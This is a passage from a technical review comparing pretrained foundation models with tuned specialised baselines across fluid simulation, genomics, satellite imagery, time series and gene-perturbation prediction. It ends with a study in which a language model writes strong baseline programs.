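| Fluid and structure moving together | 0.380 | 0.313 | 0.248 | 0.165 | 0.109 | at most 0.03 |
| Reacting, diffusing chemicals | 0.210 | 0.101 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.026 | at most 0.02 |
| Flow past a foil | 0.398 | 0.462 | 0.366 | 0.276 | 0.204 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Flow past a controlled cylinder | 0.277 | 0.921 | 0.558 | 0.150 | 0.077 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Incompressible flow with varying conditions | 0.455 | 0.567 | 0.473 | 0.332 | 0.148 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
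| Flow past a plain cylinder | 0.004 | 1.107 | 0.204 | 0.043 | 0.036 | above 1 |

On five of the six systems, Walrus needed at most a quarter as many simulations as FNO, and on two of them a single simulation was enough. Each simulation has 56 or 101 frames, though, so it provides more than one training example.

The plain cylinder is an exception. FNO had an error of 0.022 with 16 simulations. Walrus did not match that with 64, and barely matched it when Park and colleagues gave it every available simulation. The regular pattern of eddies behind a cylinder may be simple enough to learn from scratch, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

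A seventh system, in which a shock wave hits the boundary between two gases, had up to 1,024 training simulations. FNO did best with 1 and 4 simulations, and another pretrained model, Poseidon, did best with 16 or more. Poseidon's error with 256 simulations (0.111) was still slightly above FNO's with 1,024 (0.105), so Poseidon needed between 256 and 1,024 simulations to match it, a data multiple between 0.25 and 1. Poseidon had an advantage because its pretraining included other simulations of the same gas equations. Walrus was no better than FNO with any number of simulations, so a pretrained model can fail to save data even when there are only a few simulations.

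### Longer forecasts

A useful substitute for a simulator must stay accurate when its predictions become its next inputs, so Park and colleagues also measured the average error over the whole simulation, up to 91 frames. It was higher than the early error in 140 of 144 cases, typically about twice as high. With the largest training set, Walrus's error for the fluid and moving structure rose from 0.109 early on to an average of 0.740 over the whole simulation. In 12 cases, the average error was above 10, and the largest was about 10¹².

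Walrus had the lowest error over the whole simulation in 16 of 24 comparisons. But on the plain cylinder with 64 simulations, its error was 0.568 and FNO's was 0.015. On the fluid and moving structure, FNO's error stayed above 1 with every training set. Walrus's error fell just below 1 with four simulations, but this is only slightly better than predicting a constant, so the forecast is of little use.

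Park and colleagues also tested VICON, which, like UNICON, learns from examples with its weights frozen. They gave it nine pairs of earlier and later states from the same simulation. On the six systems in the table, its error was between 0.77 and 0.99 early in the simulation and always above 1 over the whole simulation. VICON did better than FNO trained on a single simulation, but much worse than fine-tuned Walrus on most systems. UNICON's success on rivers and web pages therefore does not show that frozen models can forecast detailed fluid motion.

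### How much of the saving comes from pretraining

Besides its pretraining, Walrus differs from FNO in its design and has about 13 times as many weights. Park and colleagues also chose Walrus's final version by testing forecasts over several steps, but chose FNO's by its error on a single step.

*MORPH* (2025) avoids these differences by comparing its MORPH network with and without pretraining. On a one-dimensional reaction-diffusion problem, the pretrained network fine-tuned on a quarter of the simulations beat the same network trained from scratch on all of them. On a two-dimensional stirred fluid, about 256 simulations were enough to do this. The paper describes this as less than 1% of the full set, but 256 is 1.3% of the 20,000 simulations it lists, and it also mentions using only some of those. The saving is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

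Pretraining helped much less on solids under extreme conditions. Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading*, tested MORPH and Poseidon on explosive shocks passing through layers of material and on cracks spreading through tungsten. Both models had been pretrained mainly on fluids, and they had to predict the final state directly from the first frame. At best, pretraining halved the error for the same amount of data, and its advantage shrank as the training set grew.

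For cracks, the pretrained version of MORPH was less accurate than the version trained from scratch at every training set size from 4,000 to 64,000 simulations. This resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small language models with plenty of data. Both versions used the same training settings, so a different learning rate for the pretrained network might have reduced the gap in accuracy.

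On shocks, MORPH trained from scratch beat the pretrained Poseidon at every training-set size from 100 to 1,600 simulations. Rautela and colleagues suggest that MORPH's design suits shocks better, but resolution may be a simpler explanation. MORPH worked on the original grid of 1,120 × 400 points, while Poseidon received a version reduced to 128 × 128, and the researchers enlarged its predictions before measuring the error. Fine detail lost in the reduction would increase Poseidon's error however well it had learned the physics. Training MORPH on the reduced grid too would distinguish between the two explanations.

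A better network design can also reduce the data needed, even without pretraining. In *AOT-POT* (2026), a new network trained from scratch on 128 samples of fluid flow matched a fine-tuned version of MoE-POT, an older pretrained model. Better design and pretraining also work together. On an unfamiliar wave problem, the pretrained version of the new network had an error of 0.21 with 16 samples, while DPOT, another pretrained model, had an error of 0.26 with 64.

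Specialised networks can also catch up as data grows. *PDEformer-2* (2025) reports that its pretrained model could beat networks trained from scratch, especially when data was limited. On one wave problem, however, the pretrained model led only slightly with few samples and lost that lead as more were added.

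## Genomes, satellite images and time series: pretrained models against small tuned networks

Park and colleagues compared pretrained fluid models with FNO and DeepONet. Such a comparison is informative only if the specialised networks are well tuned. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested many pretrained models, most of them domain foundation models, in three fields. They compared them with small standard networks and a simple statistical method, which they tuned and trained only on data from the target task. These simpler models matched or beat most of the pretrained ones, some of which had learned from 70 million images or 20 trillion letters of DNA.

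### An automatic workflow for tuning small models

For genomes and satellite images, Xu and colleagues used convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the input. Each filter combines k values (the kernel size) that lie d positions apart (the dilation rate), so along a DNA sequence it covers

span = (k − 1) · d + 1 letters.

A filter with seven weights (k = 7) covers 7 letters when the dilation d is 1 and 25 letters when d is 4. The best span depends on whether the useful patterns are short or spread out.

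The DASHA workflow first searches for a good kernel size and dilation rate for each layer. It then tries 200 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for up to 20 passes over the data, repeatedly dropping the worst performers. Finally, it trains the network with the best combination for 200 passes. For genomes, the workflow did all this with two standard designs, wide ResNet and UNet, and kept whichever was more accurate on validation data.

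For time series, they used linear autoregression, which is about a century old. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous p values:

y_t = c + a₁ · y_(t−1) + … + a_p · y_(t−p)

Auto-ARIMA, the usual automatic version of ARIMA, typically uses only about five previous values, so with hourly data it cannot use the value from the same time yesterday. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512 previous values and chose the number with a statistical criterion that penalises extra weights. Their largest model has 513 weights, while the pretrained models have between 1 million and 385 million.

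### Results in the three fields

In this table, the standard version is an untuned wide ResNet for genomes and satellite images, and Auto-ARIMA for time series. Higher scores are better in the first two rows, and lower scores are better in the last.

| Field and measure | Tasks | Training examples per dataset | Standard version | Tuned version | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes, average score | 18 | 5,509 to 53,276 | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
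| Satellite images, average score | 9 | 6,464 to 71,287 | 73.97 | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Time series, average error | 28 | 8,033 to 36,280 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The tuned networks' lead on genomes comes from ten tasks about histone modifications, which are chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around. The tuned networks averaged 0.69 on these tasks, compared with 0.64 for Caduceus-PH, the best pretrained model. On the other eight tasks, a version of the Nucleotide Transformer, another pretrained model, scored 0.858, slightly above the tuned networks' 0.846.

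On satellite images, the tuned network beat eight of eleven pretrained models and was at most one point behind the other three. The pretrained models might have done better with more tuning. Xu and colleagues tried only four learning rates for each, and got lower scores with them on older benchmarks than the developers had published. But they also followed the developers in choosing the pretrained models' settings without separate validation data, which favours those models.

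The tuned autoregression's error was 2.4% higher than that of TTM, the best pretrained time-series model, but lower than that of five of the nine pretrained models. Two of those five were forecasting without any training on the target data, which is harder.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a fifth of the training data. Two pretrained genome models then outperformed the tuned networks, although none had done so on average with all the data. In each of the other fields, one pretrained model was ahead. Pretraining therefore seems to help more when examples are scarcer, as it did for molecules and cosmological simulations. But a fifth of the genome data is still about 1,100 to 10,700 sequences per task, so this experiment is weak evidence about what happens with 60 examples.

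### How a weak competitor distorts the data multiple

The standard versions in the table show that a poor baseline can exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. The pretrained time-series models reduce the error by 33% to 40% compared with Auto-ARIMA, but almost all of that advantage disappears once the autoregression can use more than a few past values. On one genome task, finding the places where cells cut and rejoin RNA, the best pretrained model scored 0.984 and the untuned wide ResNet scored 0.457, but the tuned workflow reached 0.979 without any pretraining.

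A weak specialised network makes the data multiple, D_G/D_S, too small. It needs more examples to reach a given accuracy, so D_S is too large and the generalist appears to save more data than it does. If poor tuning multiplies the network's error above the floor by c and leaves the scaling exponent β unchanged, D_S grows by a factor of

c^(1/β).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generalist needs twice as many examples as a well-tuned specialised network, and that β = 0.25. If poor tuning raises the specialised network's error above the floor by 50%, D_S grows by a factor of about 5 (1.5⁴). The reported multiple is then 0.4 instead of 2, so the generalist wrongly appears to need less data. If the badly tuned network levels off before it reaches the target accuracy, the generalist will seem to reach an accuracy that a specialised design could not reach with any amount of data.

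Poor tuning of the generalist instead makes the multiple too large. Xu and colleagues' limited tuning of the satellite models may have had this effect. The more common risk applies to BigBang-Proton's genome results, because its developers compared it with another pretrained model instead of a small tuned network.

### Satellite and genome benchmarks since 2024

Newer satellite models also do not consistently beat small networks when labels are plentiful. *Cryo-Bench* (2026) compares 13 pretrained models with a U-Net trained from scratch on six datasets of ice and snow. The models outline features such as glacial lakes, and are scored by the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The U-Net averaged 69.3%, while the best pretrained model, TerraMind, averaged 67.9% with its pretrained weights frozen.

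With only 10% of the labels, the pretrained models kept 92.5% of their accuracy and the U-Net kept 86.1%, which put five of the 13 pretrained models ahead of it. The data multiple for those five was below 1 in that test, but with all the labels none of the frozen models reached the U-Net's average. After fine-tuning with a learning rate chosen separately for each model, two pretrained models beat the U-Net on glacial lakes and two others beat it on the fronts where ice breaks off glaciers into water.

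Many published differences between satellite models are too small to interpret. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) audits 152 papers and lists 47 cases in which papers report scores at least 5 points apart for what they describe as the same model and benchmark. In 18 of these, the gap is at least 10 points. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models under fixed settings. They compared pairs of the top ten classification models on single datasets and found that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped 73% of the time. The one-point deficit of Xu and colleagues' tuned network could therefore easily come from the evaluation settings.

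*GENEB* (2026) tests 40 pretrained models on the same 100 DNA classification tasks. Running the DASHA workflow on these tasks would show whether its lead extends beyond the 18 tasks of the older benchmark.

### Predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes

The dispute over baselines has been sharpest in cell biology. Biologists can switch a gene in a cell on or off and then measure the activity, or expression, of thousands of other genes. There are far too many combinations of genes to test in the laboratory, so developers have pretrained models on data from millions of cells to try to predict the results.

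Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such foundation models and two other deep networks. One dataset came from a leukaemia cell line in which experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The team fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs, repeating this with five random splits.

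Their main baseline simply adds the two separate effects:

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are the expression levels after activating gene A or gene B alone, and y_0 is the level in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If activating A raises the level of some other gene by 0.5 and activating B raises it by 0.3, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.8 when both are activated. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did.

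The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, in which the effect of a pair differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are a major reason to want a more complex model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among 124,000 possible ones. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts the level in untreated cells, which in effect predicts an interaction wherever the additive prediction is far from zero.

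The team also tested predictions for single genes that were missing from the training data. Here the baselines were the average over all the training perturbations and a linear model:

Y ≈ G · W · Pᵀ + b

The linear model uses ten numbers to describe each measured gene (G), ten to describe each gene that the experimenters altered (P), 100 fitted weights (W) and the average expression (b). None of the deep models consistently beat the linear model or even the average.

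Pretraining helped most when it used data from experiments that altered genes. When P came from similar experiments on a different cell line, the linear model consistently beat everything else. Replacing G with descriptions of genes that foundation models had learned from unaltered cells brought little benefit. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and ran the models mostly with default settings, though they asked the developers to check the code.

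### Disagreement over the measure of error

Most genes hardly change when one gene is altered, so a prediction of no change is nearly right for most of them. A model that correctly predicts the few large changes may therefore have only a slightly lower error when averaged over all genes. Miller and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that this explains most of the negative results. They used 14 datasets to check whether each of 13 measures clearly separates good predictions from uninformative ones. Mean squared error often failed to do so, but on measures that succeeded, deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one too.

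Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) discussed this reply in a talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, and pointed out that the alternative measures also have weaknesses. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out all the genes that should have stayed the same, so a model is not penalised for wrongly predicting changes in them. Another popular measure compares predicted and observed changes relative to untreated cells. Predicting the average over all perturbations scores well on this measure because perturbed cells share many differences from untreated ones.

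Li, You and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 methods across 25 datasets using 24 measures in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. For perturbations of single genes not seen in training, predicted and actual expression levels had a correlation above 0.95 on most datasets. This correlation differed little between methods, so it is nearly useless for ranking them. Measures based on changes in expression separated the methods better, but no method consistently generalised to new cell types.

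Dataset size also matters. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 600 models and also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the dataset with gene pairs. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 altered genes in each of four cell lines, some models were much better than simple baselines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

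The ten best sources of information about genes all drew on existing biological knowledge, such as known interactions between proteins or written descriptions of what each gene does. They did better than models pretrained on gene expression levels in cells. This finding is more credible because Cole and colleagues work for GenBio AI, whose own cell and protein models were among those that did worse. The written descriptions also helped with numerical predictions, although they were about the specific genes in question.

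Simple baselines have remained hard to beat. *OCCAM* (November 2026) introduces a model that ranked first among five trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but in only 5 when simple baselines were included. On an unfamiliar cell line, the five trained models had average errors of 0.14 to 0.20 in predicting expression levels, compared with 0.014 for predicting the average of the untreated cells.

### Baselines written by a language model

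Strong baselines take time to build, which is one reason so many papers lack them. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to build them. They collected 36 prediction tasks from studies that presented deep-learning methods in leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. For each task, Claude received the training data and wrote one program, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four CPU cores, without internet access or pretrained weights. The team made five attempts per task.

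They measured each baseline by how much of the published method's advantage it recovered:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. One task was to work out the force of a person's fingers from electrical recordings inside the muscles. The trivial error was 5.59 and the published network's error was 1.95. Claude's baseline had a strength of 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91:

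(1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) ≈ 1.01.

It therefore did slightly better than the published network. Across all 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. It also came close to or beat NucleicBERT, a pretrained model, at predicting how RNA folds.

As with UNICON's rescaled scores, a baseline can have a high strength and still be much less accurate than the published network. In a task on carbon-chain energies, the trivial error was 11.2 and the network's was 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 0.95 would have an error of about 0.80, roughly three times the network's. This matters most in tasks like force fields, where the trivial rule's error is far larger than the error scientists can accept.

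The baselines recovered less than half of the advantage on six tasks:

- how strongly molecules stick to catalysts
- the energies of DHA, a fatty acid
- the energies of different shapes of a molecule
- which mutations alter a gene's activity
- where in the cell a protein ends up
- whether two strands of DNA bind

In all six tasks, the program had to work from raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates instead of a ready-made table. The RNA and carbon-chain tasks had similar inputs and went well, so the input format can't be the whole explanation. Some attempts at each of the six tasks also crashed. Of the 180 attempts overall, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting these as zero lowers the mean strength to 79.6%.

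The results may also slightly overstate Claude's ability. Some of the papers could have been in its pretraining data, and the task descriptions included the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. None of the descriptions included the test answers.

### A general-purpose model as the author of a specialised one

These experiments also suggest using a general-purpose model to write the specialised model rather than to make the predictions. Of the 157 programs that worked, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used a neural-network library. Such programs avoid the limits on rows and columns that Garnelo and Czarnecki described for a language model predicting directly.

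Ellington and colleagues also tested how much data the programs need, using nine tasks (four of them also among the 36) and only the paper's abstract as background. The median strength was 0.83 with all the training rows, 0.80 with half of them and 0.62 with a tenth, but eight or nine tasks are too few to rule out chance as the cause of these declines. With no training rows, Claude had to rely on its prior knowledge, and the strength fell to 0.17.

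Writing the program also requires knowing how to set up the problem. In the finger-force task, the original instructions asked for a separate model for each person and direction of movement. When Ellington and colleagues removed this instruction, the strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15, which corresponds to an error of about 5.0 instead of 1.9. More time may help with some tasks. The mean strength on the nine tasks rose from 0.88 to 0.96 when Claude had five hours to revise its program, but this difference could be due to chance.

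Ellington and colleagues also mention AIDE, which searches through many versions of a program for the most accurate one, and Agentomics, which can build biomedical foundation models into the programs it writes, so a scientist can combine pretraining with a tailored design. To find out when a language model should predict directly instead of writing a program, researchers could give it the same 30, 300 and 3,000 labelled rows, once as examples in its prompt and once as training data for a program it writes.
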